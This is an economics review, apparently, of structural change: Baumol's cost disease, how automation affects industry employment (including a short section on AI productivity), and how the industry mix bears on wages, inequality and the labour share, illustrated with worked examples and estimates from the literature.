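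Errors of this kind affect total growth only when they concern final products. If statisticians underestimate the growth of business services, they also underestimate how much of those services car makers buy, and so overestimate car makers' own productivity growth. The two errors cancel if both outputs and inputs are properly adjusted for price changes. Errors for restaurants, schools and hospitals don't cancel in this way, because their services are final products. As these industries expand, measured growth can therefore slow even if the error in each stays the same. For example, if statisticians underestimate annual growth in health care by one percentage point, they underestimate total growth by 0.05 points when health care is 5% of the economy, and by 0.15 points when it is 15%.

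All the calculations so far take each industry's productivity growth as given, an assumption that Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2025) drop in *The Structural Transformation of Innovation*. Using patents since the 1850s and post-war data on research spending and TFP, they find that innovation moved from agriculture to manufacturing and, more recently, to services. In their model, innovation follows demand, because a new idea is worth more in a larger market. It also depends on how much an industry can borrow from discoveries made elsewhere. Fitted to American data, the model predicts that future cost disease will be minimal and that productivity growth may recover.

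This is the most optimistic answer to Baumol, and it has some merit, because people look for ways to improve what takes up most of the economy. But a large market hasn't been enough so far in hospitals, where measured productivity has barely risen since the war despite enormous spending. It is hard to tell from these data whether that reflects a real limit or bad statistics.

### Forecasts for the United States and Europe

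The future drag depends heavily on whether the slow services crowd out the fast ones. Duernecker and colleagues estimate that goods and services as a whole are complements, but that stagnant and progressive services are substitutes. A family that finds restaurants too expensive can buy more of its food from a supermarket, which moves spending from a stagnant service to a progressive one. Stagnant services did gain a larger share of service-sector value added until the 1970s. The share then levelled off, even though their relative price rose faster than before. (Their share of service employment went on rising.)

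In Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi's model, stagnant services can take over the economy only if their productivity grows fast enough, which rules out Baumol's worst case. If it grows too slowly, their prices rise so much that buyers switch away, even though these services are luxuries that people want more of as they get richer. Goods are also down to about a fifth of the American economy, so little activity is left to shift from goods to services. In the CEPR column, the three economists estimate that the drag on growth over the next 60 years will be less than half of what it was after the war.

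Europe may fare worse. *Structural Change and Productivity Growth in Europe* (Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez, 2021) finds that changes in the industry mix since 1970 lowered labour productivity growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year, out of average growth of 2%, in the 14 countries that made up most of the EU before it expanded eastward. The effect ranged from about 0.1 points in Portugal and Sweden to 0.8 in Spain. The paper projected a further drag of about 0.35 points for the following ten years.

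They give two reasons for the difference from the United States. Productivity in European services grows by only 0.6% a year, against 2.4% in both agriculture and industry. They also expect stagnant services to become a larger share of the service sector in Europe, while the American mix of services stays about the same. With those growth rates, moving a tenth of the economy from industry to services would lower growth by only 0.18 points, so most of a 0.35-point drag within ten years would have to come from shifts among services.

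Such a projection is sensitive to how finely services are divided. Şen (2020), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector, Baumol's Cost Disease*, concludes that cost disease becomes less important as countries develop. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez say this conclusion extends to European countries, and suggest that their results differ because Şen splits services into two groups while they use nine. Nine groups can capture more of the movement between services but require more elasticities, each of which could be wrong. The European forecast deserves less confidence than the estimate of the past drag.

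In its 2026 study, the Bundesbank took another approach, which includes sales between industries. Its economists built an eight-sector model for Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the United States. They used it to calculate how much a permanent 1% rise in one sector's TFP would raise labour productivity across the economy, given the economic structure of 1970 (1980 for the United States) and that of 2020.

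In the euro area countries, an improvement in manufacturing now benefits the whole economy markedly less than it did in 1970. Other industries buy fewer of their inputs from manufacturers, and manufactured goods are a smaller part of consumption and investment. The same improvement in a group of services that includes information technology and professional work now generally benefits the economy more than it did. Most of that increase comes from final demand, and a smaller part comes from sales to other businesses.

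TFP growth in those services differed sharply between countries. From 1999 to 2019, TFP fell on average in Germany, Italy and Spain, and its growth weakened in France. By this measure, the sectors that gained influence were mostly becoming less efficient. Manufacturing TFP growth also slowed in all four countries, and in Italy it dropped to less than a quarter of its 1980–98 rate. The United States had also recorded large efficiency losses in these services before 1999, but afterwards it had the fastest TFP growth of the five countries, mainly because of information and communication.

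A shift to services therefore doesn't have to mean slow growth. Americans moved further into services than Europeans did, and their service industries performed better. The European figures are also hard to take literally, since it is hard to see why German firms would have become worse at providing professional services over two decades. Some of the decline may be due to poor measurement of output.

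### Slower growth and living standards

The model of Ngai and Pissarides produces steady growth even as workers move into sectors where productivity grows slowly. This seems to contradict the analysis above because the model and the national accounts measure growth in different units.

In the earlier example, productivity grows by 3% a year in goods and not at all in services. Everyone earns the same wage, and an hour's wage buys 3% more goods each year. Total income, measured in goods at current prices, therefore grows by 3% a year forever. Yet the quantities of goods and services that people actually get grow by 1.5% a year at first and by 0.6% after 46 years. The 3% figure is correct, but it measures growth in the goods people could buy if they gave up services.

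*Quantity Measurement, Balanced Growth, and Welfare in Multi-Sector Growth Models* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2019) shows how much measured growth depends on the way GDP is counted. Many growth models measure GDP in units of investment goods, such as machines, which have become cheaper relative to consumption. Most rich countries' national accounts instead use the Fisher index, the geometric mean of total quantity growth calculated at last year's prices and at this year's prices. Measured in investment goods, postwar American growth was roughly constant and 1.03 percentage points a year faster than on the Fisher index, which shows growth slowing.

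The Fisher index is the better guide to living standards because, under certain conditions, it approximates the change in people's welfare. One condition is that people buy things in the same proportions whatever their income. The household surveys in the previous section contradict this, so the approximation is rough.

Although growth slows, the people in the example still have 60% more goods and 60% more services after 46 years than they started with. An hour's pay buys four times as many goods as before and the same amount of services, so services have become more expensive only relative to goods.

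A government could prevent the slowdown by forbidding workers to leave the goods sector. After 46 years, people would have four times as many goods and no more services than at the start. Valued at cost, output would still be growing by 1.5% a year instead of 0.6%. But these people want goods and services in fixed proportions, so the extra goods would be useless to them, and they would be worse off than if the workers had moved. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez likewise conclude that pushing activity back into agriculture and industry would lower welfare, if markets work as their model assumes. They and the Bundesbank recommend raising productivity within services instead.

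Cost disease does cause trouble when taxes pay for the stagnant services. In the example, services go from 50% of all spending to 80%. If the government provided them, it would have to raise taxes from half of everyone's income to four-fifths. People could afford this, because the remaining fifth would buy 60% more goods than the original half did, but they might still refuse to pay. Baumol wrote the 1967 article largely about American cities, whose budgets kept growing although their services seemed no better. Reforming mayors took office expecting to find waste and corruption, and were puzzled when removing them didn't free enough money.

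## When automation raises or lowers an industry's employment

Automation can raise or lower an industry's employment, depending mainly on how much more of its product people buy when the price falls. In Baumol's account, the industries whose productivity grows fastest lose workers, but many industries have hired more people while machines made each worker far more productive.

### One industry

Suppose workers in an industry become twice as productive. Labour is the only cost, wages stay the same, and competition forces the price down by half. If h is the price elasticity of demand, buyers take 2^h times as much. Each unit needs half the labour, so employment changes by the factor

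2^h × ½ = 2^(h − 1).

| h | Quantity sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | down 29% |
| 1 | × 2 | unchanged |
| 2 | × 4 | doubled |

The logic is the same as in the formula for sectors, except that h describes demand for one product and e describes substitution between whole sectors. Faster productivity growth makes an industry shed workers faster when h is below one and hire faster when h is above one.

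Labour is rarely the only cost, though. If wages make up 30% of the price and other costs stay the same, doubling labour productivity lowers the price by only 15%. Employment then falls by about 31% even at h = 2, and h would have to be about 4.3 for the industry to keep all its workers. Over several decades, materials and machines usually get cheaper too, so the simple formula works better for a century of progress than for a single invention.

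### Why demand runs out

In *AI and Jobs* (2018), the economist James Bessen explains why h falls as a product gets cheaper. He starts from Jules Dupuit's 1844 idea that people have many uses for a product, some worth more to them than others. They buy enough for every use that is worth more than the price. In the early 19th century, the average American adult had one set of clothes, according to Bessen's column *Automation and jobs*, so cheaper cloth satisfied a large unmet demand. By the middle of the 20th century, most people had full closets, and further price cuts increased cloth sales far less.

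In the model, F(p) is the share of all possible uses that are worth less than the price p. Demand, as a fraction of its maximum, is then 1 − F(p). Bessen proves that for several common distributions of uses, h is above one at high prices and below one at low prices. The exponential distribution gives the simplest numbers, because h is proportional to the price. Here is an industry that starts with h = 4 and passes on every productivity gain:

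| Productivity | h | Quantity, % of maximum | Employment (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 4 | 2 | 100 |
| × 2 | 2 | 14 | 369 |
| × 4 | 1 | 37 | 502 |
| × 8 | 0.5 | 61 | 414 |
| × 16 | 0.25 | 78 | 266 |
| × 32 | 0.125 | 88 | 151 |

Productivity doubles at every step, yet employment rises fivefold and then loses most of the gain.

Bessen fitted a similar model, with a lognormal distribution, to American data on cotton cloth (including synthetics from 1930), steel and motor vehicles. The productivity growth rates come from a longer draft, Bessen (2017), *Automation and Jobs*, and the falls in labour per unit follow from them.

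| | Cotton cloth | Steel | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour, % a year | 2.9 (1820–1995) | 2.4 (1860–1982) | 1.4 (1910–2007) |
| Fall in labour per unit over those years | over 99% | about 95% | about 74% |
| Elasticity at the start | 2.13 (1810) | 3.49 (1860) | 6.77 (1910) |
| Elasticity at the end | 0.02 (1995) | 0.16 (1982) | 0.15 (2007) |

Output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold during the 19th century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the labour needed to make it more than tripled. Rapid growth followed particular inventions: the power loom, which reached American mills in 1814, the Bessemer steelmaking process in 1856, and Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913. Productivity grew more slowly in car making than in cotton, but employment grew faster and peaked nearly a century later.

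The declines were just as large. The textile industry had 350,000 production workers in 1950, 120,000 in 1995 and 16,000 in 2011. Steel had 550,000 in 1950 and 100,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes 71% of the textile losses and 80% of the steel losses between 1950 and 2011 to productivity growing faster than demand. After 1995, however, this gap explains only about a third of the textile losses. Americans were buying clothes sewn abroad from foreign cloth, so the mills lost their customers even though the country imported little cloth directly.

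At the level of whole sectors, these histories are hard to explain by the price mechanism alone. In the 19th century, output per hour grew by about 3% a year in cotton and steel and by 2.3% to 2.6% in growing corn, oats and wheat. If e between farm products and manufactures was below one, price changes alone should have moved workers into farming. Workers instead moved from farming to manufacturing, partly because incomes were rising and partly, on Bessen's account, because cloth and steel were still expensive enough that demand for them was very elastic.

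### Whether the savings reach buyers

A firm with little competition can keep the savings from automation as profit. If a 1% rise in productivity lowers the price by only k percent, employment changes by (k × h − 1) percent, where h is the price elasticity of demand. The industry gains workers only if h exceeds 1/k. If half of each gain reaches buyers, h has to exceed 2, compared with 1 when the full gain reaches them.

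To check this, Bessen compared output per hour with the ratio of wages to the product's price. The correlation was 0.98 for textiles and 0.88 for steel. For steel it was also 0.98 until 1974, after which energy and materials made up a growing share of costs. This is decent evidence that prices moved with labour costs in two competitive industries in the past, though a high correlation is possible even if prices fell by less than labour costs. It gives little reason to expect the same from an industry with two or three dominant sellers.

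### Whether the demand curves are real

Bessen's demand curves can also be criticized as inferred after the fact. He could observe how much cloth Americans bought as productivity rose, but not how much they would have bought at other prices in the same year. A boom in demand might itself have changed productivity, for instance by bringing less efficient mills into use. Statistical tests suggested this could be a problem for cotton and cars. Bessen therefore repeated the predictions with a simpler model that used only the calendar year in place of productivity. The results were similar for textiles and steel, but the match was looser for cars. This check is weaker than it seems, because incomes, cities and tastes also changed steadily over time.

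A bigger problem is that the elasticities in the table combine the effects of prices and incomes. In the version of the model behind them, demand depends on the price relative to wages, so doubling everyone's wage has the same effect as halving the price. Bessen argues that prices mattered far more than incomes, because output per hour in cotton textiles rose over 800-fold between 1810 and 2011 while GDP per person rose only 30-fold. But if cloth became 800 times cheaper relative to wages, and wages grew about as fast as GDP per person, then cloth became only about 27 times cheaper relative to other products. The remaining 30-fold change came from higher incomes and is about half of the total on a log scale. If incomes had a stronger effect than the model assumes, an industry that automated while the rest of the economy stayed the same would have gained fewer workers than the elasticities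 imply.

The model also assumes a maximum quantity, so h must eventually fall, and the data can only show when. A good fit to two centuries of cloth data doesn't show where legal advice or medical scans are on their own curves.

A fairer test is to predict something new. Bessen reasoned that if demand for manufactures is closer to its maximum than demand for most other products, computers should be worse for employment in manufacturing than elsewhere. Between 1984 and 2007, average levels of computer use went with employment growth about 1% a year faster outside manufacturing and about 3% a year slower within it. When Bessen compared each industry only with its own record over time, manufacturing still did worse, but computer use went with slower job growth in both groups. The evidence therefore supports the prediction that computers are worse for manufacturing employment better than it supports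 the claim that computers add jobs.

### From one industry to total labour demand

When one industry sheds workers, total demand for labour can still rise. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, provide a way to add up the effects. They treat production as a collection of tasks, each of which people or machines can do, and they measure labour demand by the total wage bill. The wage bill equals total income times the labour share, which is the part of income that goes to workers. Four main forces change it:

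- The productivity effect is the rise in labour demand that comes from cheaper production. People can afford more, and producing more takes workers.
- Task displacement is the transfer to machines of tasks that workers used to do. It lowers the labour share of the industry where it happens.
- New tasks are kinds of work that people do better than machines, such as maintaining the robots in a warehouse. They raise the labour share, and Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.
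- The composition effect arises when activity moves between industries with different labour shares. If spending shifts from oil refining to nursing, the wage bill rises even if neither industry changes how it works.

(They also make a smaller adjustment for firms using more or less capital as wages change.)

In a hypothetical economy made up of factories and care homes, each industry earns $50. Factories pay 50% of their income to workers (their labour share), and care homes pay 70%. Total income then grows by 10%, and care homes grow from half of the economy to 60%. Machines take over factory tasks, which lowers the factories' labour share to 40%, and new tasks raise the care homes' labour share to 72%.

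| Step | Wage bill |
|---|---|
| Start | $60.00 |
| Productivity effect | + $6.00 |
| Composition effect | + $2.20 |
| Task displacement | − $4.40 |
| New tasks | + $1.32 |
| End | $65.12 |

Workers as a group earn 8.5% more, but total income grows by 10%, so the labour share falls from 60% to 59.2%. With a smaller productivity gain, workers could have earned less than before. A self-checkout machine that costs almost as much as a cashier displaces the same tasks as a very cheap one, but it leaves shoppers with hardly any extra money to spend. Bessen objects that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when employment was rising and when it was falling. Both points can be right, because Acemoglu and Restrepo study total labour demand and Bessen studies single industries.

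For the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate these contributions to the growth of the wage bill per person, after inflation:

| Contribution, % a year | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Task displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| New tasks | +0.47 | +0.35 |

The composition effect was small in both periods. In the forty years before 1987, new tasks offset task displacement almost exactly. After 1987, displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, and new tasks appeared more slowly. Together these changes reduced labour demand growth by about 0.35 percentage points a year, or roughly 10% over thirty years. Slower productivity growth had more than twice that effect, reducing labour demand growth by about 0.9 points a year compared with the earlier period.

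Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these figures from changes in each industry's labour share, not from a count of tasks. They remove the part of each change that wages and capital costs can explain, then treat a remaining fall as task displacement and a remaining rise as new tasks. They also assume that an industry does only one of the two in any five-year period, so an industry that automated a tenth of its work and created just as much new work would show no change. This makes both figures likely underestimates, although it affects the balance between them less. A more serious problem is that the labour share can also fall because firms raise their profit margins or move labour-intensive work abroad, and the method can record this as task displacement even though no machine replaced anyone.

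Lists of occupations miss much of the change that automation causes, because most tasks evidently come and go within jobs that keep their names. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, only elevator operator had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation, according to Bessen. Forecasting new occupations is harder still. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review of research on AI by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, found no academic work that does so systematically. Estimates of the jobs at risk are therefore much further developed than estimates of the jobs that might replace them.

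### Where the jobs reappear

In *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, Autor and Salomons (2018) studied whether technological progress in one industry creates jobs in others. They followed 28 industries in 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2007 and measured progress by growth in total factor productivity (TFP). For each industry in a given country, they used the average TFP growth of the same industry in the other countries, so that an error in one country's employment figures would not distort both sides of the comparison.

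They then estimated how progress affected employment in four places:

| Where employment changes | Effect on total employment, % a year |
|---|---|
| In the industry that improves | −0.22 |
| In industries that buy from it | +0.35 |
| In industries that sell to it | +0.05 |
| Everywhere, through higher incomes | +0.30 |
| Total | +0.48 |

Over 37 years, the direct losses add up to about 8% of employment and the net gain to nearly 20%. The gain among suppliers is too small to distinguish from zero. The gain among customers is large because cheaper inputs help them expand. It is especially important when the improving industry sells to services that employ many people, as telecommunications, wholesale trade and transport did.

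Workers' share of income, the labour share, did not recover in the same way. The estimates imply that technological progress lowered it by about six percentage points over the period, from an average of about 67%. Most of the fall happened within the improving industries, and no gain elsewhere offset it. The changing industry mix also lowered the share slightly, but only because of real estate, which pays very little of its income to workers. Without real estate, the changing mix would have raised the share a little.

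These figures also give a rough estimate of how prices and demand responded. When an industry's TFP grew by an extra 2.6%, its real output rose by about 1.2% relative to other industries, while the value of that output at current prices fell by about 0.6%. Its relative price must therefore have fallen by about 1.8%, which suggests that buyers received roughly 70% of the gain through lower prices. The 70% is approximate because the TFP figures come from other countries. Dividing the rise in output by the fall in price gives an h of about 0.7, and an h below one fits Bessen's picture of industries past their peak.

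John Haltiwanger, one of two economists who published objections alongside the paper, doubted that TFP measures innovation at all, since about 45% of the American industries had falling TFP over the whole period and technology seldom gets worse. Autor and Salomons had already repeated the direct estimates with patents instead of TFP. More patenting was also associated with lower employment and a lower labour share in the same industry, though most of the employment estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. They didn't use patents to estimate the gains in other industries, so the positive estimates in the table still depend on TFP.

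Haltiwanger also pointed out that individual firms tend to add workers when their total factor productivity rises. The industry as a whole can still lose jobs, because a firm that improves can take customers from rivals that employ more people for the same output. This may be one reason studies of robots disagree. In Bessen's summary of that research, one study of firms finds that those adopting robots hire more people, while studies of industries and regions find either no effect on employment or a negative one.

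Richard Rogerson argued that the results are correlations and provide little evidence about causes. The method also leaves out how much people want to work. Higher wages make an hour of work more rewarding, but they also let people work less without losing income. In a standard model these two effects can cancel out, leaving total employment unaffected by productivity.

This objection most weakens the estimated gain from higher incomes. Autor and Salomons estimated that gain by comparing total output with employment in each industry, without controlling for the country, the year or the business cycle. A boom or a growing population raises both output and employment, so the +0.30 probably includes a good deal that technology didn't cause. If we drop it entirely, the total is still +0.18. But if the number of people who want to work barely changes, even that figure mostly reflects workers moving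 between industries rather than more people having jobs.

### Applying the formula to AI

AI has raised productivity by 15% to 30% in field experiments, according to a review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. If a whole industry gained 30% and passed all of it on through lower prices, the formula gives 12% fewer workers at h = 0.5 and 30% more at h = 2. Actual changes would probably be smaller at first, because the experiments cover selected tasks and most jobs include others. In the review's employment evidence, which comes mostly from online freelancing, demand is falling for writing and translation and rising for AI-related work. Most measures of "exposure" to AI can't predict whether an industry's employment will rise or fall, because they record only whether a machine could do a task and contain no information about h.

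The formula also assumes that producing more requires people. If AI can do all of the work, extra sales create no jobs in the industry, however elastic demand is. In 2018 Bessen expected complete automation to stay uncommon for 10 or 20 years, because the AI of the time could not do many of the tasks that make up a job. AI has improved a great deal since then, so his forecast is now much less certain than the formula's arithmetic.

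## How the industry mix affects wages and inequality

A change in the industry mix can make incomes more or less equal in three ways. Some industries pay better than others, so moving workers between them changes the spread of wages. Growing industries may need more graduates than shrinking ones, which raises graduates' pay. Industries also divide their income differently between workers and the owners of capital, so a change in the mix can alter workers' share of total income. In the United States, pay gaps between industries and rising demand for graduates have both widened wage inequality. Workers' share of income has also fallen, but almost entirely because of changes within industries.

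### Moving from low pay to high pay

Kuznets argued in the 1950s that inequality first rises and then falls as workers leave farming for better-paid work. Suppose farm work pays 1, factory work pays 3, and a share p of all workers have factory jobs. The average wage is 1 + 2p. A factory worker earns 2(1 − p) more than the average and a farm worker earns 2p less, so the variance of wages is

p × 4(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × 4p² = 4p(1 − p).

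The table also shows the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and close to 1 when one person earns everything.

| Share in factories (p) | Average wage | Variance | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 37% | 1.7 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

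Nobody's wage falls, and everyone who moves triples their pay. Inequality rises at first only because some people move before others. The Gini coefficient peaks before the variance does because it measures gaps relative to the average wage, which keeps growing.

In the example, everyone in a sector earns the same and workers move only from low pay to high pay. Many workers in rich countries have instead left a sector with mid-level pay. Suppose basic services pay 1, factories pay 2 and professional services pay 3, with a share q of workers in factories and the rest split evenly between the two service sectors. The average wage is always 2, and the variance of wages is 1 − q. If factories shrink from 40% of employment to 10%, the variance rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and it will fall again only if workers later leave one service sector for the other.

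### The shrinking middle

American data look much like the three-sector example. In *Job Polarization and Structural Change*, Bárány and Siegel (2017) used census data from 1950 to 2007 to compare manufacturing, broadly defined, with low-skilled services (such as shops, entertainment and personal services) and high-skilled services (such as finance, professional work and public administration). Since 1960, manufacturing has lost employment share to both groups. Manufacturing workers earn more than workers in low-skilled services and less than those in high-skilled services. Since the 1960s, their pay has grown more slowly than pay in either group, even after adjusting for gender, race and experience.

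Job polarization is the loss of jobs and relative pay in the middle of the wage range. Bárány and Siegel found signs of it as early as the 1950s and clear evidence from the 1960s, well before computers could have had much effect. Yet economists usually describe polarization by occupation and attribute it to computers. They argue that computers replaced routine work, such as operating machines and keeping records. In this view, computers also helped people who do abstract work, such as managers and engineers, and had little effect on manual work such as cleaning and caring.

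They also split the change between 1960 and 2007 in each occupation group's share of employment into the part that comes from shifts between 11 industries and the part that comes from changes in the jobs within each industry.

| Occupation group | Total change, points | From the industry mix | Within industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | +5.7 | +4.4 | +1.3 |
| Routine | −19.1 | −10.0 | −9.1 |
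| Abstract | +13.5 | +5.6 | +7.8 |

The changing industry mix accounts for about half of the fall in routine work. When industries are grouped into only three broad sectors, it accounts for a third, because shifts between industries in the same sector no longer count as changes in the mix. Industry effects account for roughly 50% to 70% of the growth in manual workers' pay relative to routine workers' pay, and for all of the growth in abstract workers' relative pay.

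Bárány and Siegel explain this by adding to the price mechanism of Ngai and Pissarides the assumption that each person is better at some kinds of work than at others. When services need more workers, they therefore have to raise pay to attract people better suited to factories. The model reproduces 62% to 99% of the employment shifts between the three sectors, but only 33% to 59% of the relative wage gains in services.

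It also suggests that the productivity figures behind cost disease need correcting. The workers who stay in a shrinking sector tend to be the best at its work, so its productivity seems to grow faster than its technology improves. In the model, this exaggerates the gaps in productivity growth between sectors by 27% to 35%.

One weakness of the decomposition is that shifts between industries may themselves result from the automation of routine jobs. If machines take over routine work, costs fall most in industries that use a lot of it, and those industries then lose workers. In a later review, *Job polarization, structural transformation and biased technological change* (2018), Bárány and Siegel show why the two explanations are hard to separate. Most of the fall in routine employment happened in manufacturing, and nearly all of manufacturing's job losses were in routine work, so either explanation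 fits most of the data. The early start of polarization is evidence against computers as the only cause, but not against older kinds of machinery.

*The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (David Autor and David Dorn, 2013) provides some evidence on the effects of computers by comparing local labour markets from 1980 to 2005. Places that had specialized in routine work adopted more information technology. More of their less-educated workers moved into service occupations such as cleaning, catering and personal care, and earnings there grew at the top and bottom of the wage range.

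Rising incomes can also shift jobs and pay away from middle-skill workers, because people spend a growing share of their budgets on services that employ either highly paid or poorly paid workers. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* estimates this effect by comparing a model of the United States with a version in which income does not affect the industry mix. Between 1980 and 2016, the effect explains 42% of the rise in high-skill workers' relative wages and 210% of the rise for low-skill workers, whose relative wages would have risen more if other forces had not held them down. It explains less of the growth in hours, 26% for high-skill workers and 51% for low-skill workers. About a quarter of the effect comes from growing income inequality, which suggests that inequality adds to polarization as well as resulting from it.

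### Whether services mean worse jobs

The shift to services moves some workers into worse jobs, as when a machinist becomes a shop assistant, but it also adds better-paid ones. Between 1960 and 2007, abstract work gained more than twice as many percentage points of employment as manual work. Much of the growth in abstract work was in high-skilled services, which pay more than manufacturing.

The stronger complaint is that services offer fewer middle-wage jobs. In the three-sector example, average pay stays the same however many factories close, but a factory worker who can't get a professional job loses half their wage. So an economy can gain more good jobs than bad ones while many former factory workers end up worse off.

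### The demand for graduates

The growth of high-skilled services also raises demand for graduates across the whole economy. *Skill-Biased Structural Change* (Buera, Kaboski and colleagues, 2020) covers four industries in which graduates receive the largest share of pay: education, health and social work, finance, and business services. In 15 rich countries, these industries' share of value added grew steadily with income, rising by about 20 percentage points as GDP per person rose from $10,000 to $40,000. Their share of all pay rose by about 30 points.

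In the United States, the share of value added from industries that rely heavily on graduates rose from 25% in 1977 to 39% in 2005. In 1977, graduates received 50% of the pay in these industries and 18% elsewhere, or 26% overall. If graduates' share of pay within each group had stayed the same, the changing industry mix would have raised the overall figure to about 30%. It reached 47% because that share also rose in both groups.

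The skill premium is how much more graduates earn than other workers. Buera and colleagues measure it by dividing the pay of college-educated men aged 35 to 44 by that of men the same age who finished only high school. It rose from 1.33 in 1977 to 1.88 in 2005, although graduates became much more plentiful. They used a model with two sectors to separate the causes:

| Step | Skill premium |
|---|---|
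| Actual premium in 1977 | 1.33 |
| With the 2005 supply of graduates and 1977 technology | 0.87 |
| Productivity growth that favours neither group | + 0.18 |
| Technology that favours graduates | + 0.77 |
| Interaction between the two | + 0.06 |
| Actual premium in 2005 | 1.88 |

The 0.18 comes from structural transformation. The model treats the graduate-heavy industries as one sector and the rest of the economy as the other. Productivity grew faster in the rest of the economy, and price and income effects together moved spending towards the graduate-heavy industries. This raised the demand for graduates even though this part of technical progress did not make graduates more useful than other workers. Together with some or all of the interaction, this accounts for 18% to 24% of the total rise of 1.01 that technology caused. In ten other rich countries, that share ranges from about 15% to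 almost 50%, with a median of 23%.

An influential 1992 study by Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy attributed only about 11% of the rise in the premium between 1979 and 1987 to shifts between industries. Buera and colleagues applied that method to their own data and got a similar figure when they weighted industries by pay, but only 5.7% when they weighted them by value added, as in their model. Two changes then raised the estimate.

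The first step was to treat higher pay among people of the same age, sex and education as a sign of greater skill, which brought the estimate to 12.9%. This is questionable because if banks pay more than schools for equally able graduates, for example by sharing high profits with staff, the method wrongly counts the extra pay as extra skill.

The second was to use the full model instead of the observed change in the mix. In the model, the growing number of graduates and the rising premium would on their own have shrunk the graduate-heavy industries' share from 25% to 21%. Structural transformation therefore had to add 18 points to produce the 14-point rise in the data. This reasoning is sound, but the result depends on the model. An estimate of 10% to 25% seems reasonable, which leaves most of the rise in the premium to other causes. Not all of these are technological. The model has no trade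 unions or minimum wage, so their decline shows up in it as technology that favours graduates.

### Income from labour and income from capital

The labour share of the whole economy is an average of the labour shares of its industries, weighted by value added. Any change in it therefore splits into change within industries and the composition effect:

change in labour share = Σ (average weight × change in the industry's labour share) + Σ (average labour share × change in the industry's weight).

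Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013) applied this formula to American businesses outside farming. They used the payroll share, which leaves out the self-employed. The official labour share assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees, and part of its measured decline comes from that assumption.

| Period | Payroll share | Change within sectors | Change from the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
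| 1948–87 | 56.8% to 57.4% | +3.5 points | −2.7 points |
| 1987–2011 | 57.4% to 53.7% | −3.6 points | −0.1 points |

Before 1987, activity moved from manufacturing to services that paid less of their income to workers. This would have lowered the payroll share, but workers' share rose within most service sectors and offset it. The labour share looked so stable that economists treated it almost as a law. After 1987, the mix changed just as visibly but made almost no difference, as the main sectors show:

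| Sector | Share of value added, 1987 to 2011 | Payroll share, 1987 to 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Durable manufacturing (such as cars) | 12.3% to 7.0% | 78.7% to 68.4% |
| Other manufacturing (such as food) | 8.2% to 6.3% | 62.3% to 40.4% |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 22.6% to 19.3% | 58.2% to 53.8% |
| Financial activities | 21.2% to 23.6% | 24.8% to 24.9% |
| Professional and business services | 9.6% to 14.6% | 70.9% to 72.5% |
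| Education and health | 6.9% to 10.1% | 85.0% to 86.3% |

The growing sectors included finance, which pays little of its income to employees, but also education, health and professional services, which pay a lot. Their effects roughly cancelled out. Nearly all of the fall in employees' share of income happened within the top three sectors in the table. In durable manufacturing, for instance, the share fell by 10.3 points. Multiplied by the sector's average weight of 9.7%, that lowered the share for the whole economy by 1.0 point. Elsby and colleagues cite research that also found the industry mix had little effect in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United Kingdom.

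Changes in consumer spending may have raised the labour share. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, finds that richer American households spend relatively more on labour-intensive goods and services, so demand shifts towards these products as the economy grows. If that shift raised the labour share, changes in how industries produce must have lowered it by more than it fell overall.

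The division of pay among workers has changed far more than the division of income between workers and capital. According to Elsby and colleagues, the bottom 90% of employees received 75% of all payroll income in 1948 and 54% in 2010. Payroll's share of total income fell by only about three percentage points over almost the same period.

### If machines take over office work

Sachs expects AI to reduce graduates' pay advantage and send more income to the owners of capital. In *R&D, Structural Transformation, and the Distribution of Income* (2019), Sachs argues that automation was lowering workers' share of income long before 2000, but that other changes hid the effect. Since 1987, workers' share of income in goods industries has fallen from 61.7% to 48.9%. Their share rose in professional services, which were harder to automate, and economic activity shifted towards those services.

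The figures of Elsby and colleagues support only part of this. Manufacturing's payroll share fell steeply after 1987 but rose slightly before then, so if automation was already taking income from workers in earlier decades, this measure doesn't show it. Sachs has a better case on workers without a bachelor's degree, whose share of all earnings fell from 72.7% in 1975 to 46.1% about forty years later. They also became a smaller part of the workforce, but their average pay still fell from about 87% to about 72% of the overall average.

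Sachs's model of a goods industry shows how automation can produce these trends. Output depends on production tasks P, office tasks N and buildings B:

Q = P^a × N^b × B^(1 − a − b).

Workers or machines can do production tasks, and each machine does the work of t people. Investors choose between machines and buildings, and buy machines only if t times the production wage is more than the return on buildings. That requires

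t > ((1 − a − b) / a) × (production workers / capital).

As an economy accumulates capital, this threshold falls, so even fairly crude machines become worth buying.

In a hypothetical case with a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, there are ten production workers, five office workers and ten units of capital. Each unit of capital used as a machine does the work of two people. Office workers can take production jobs, but production workers can't do office work.

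| | No automation | Machines do production tasks | Machines do office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 109 | 118 |
| Production wage | 100 | 63 | 84 |
| Office wage | 150 | 163 | 84 |
| Labour share | 70% | 53% | 43% |

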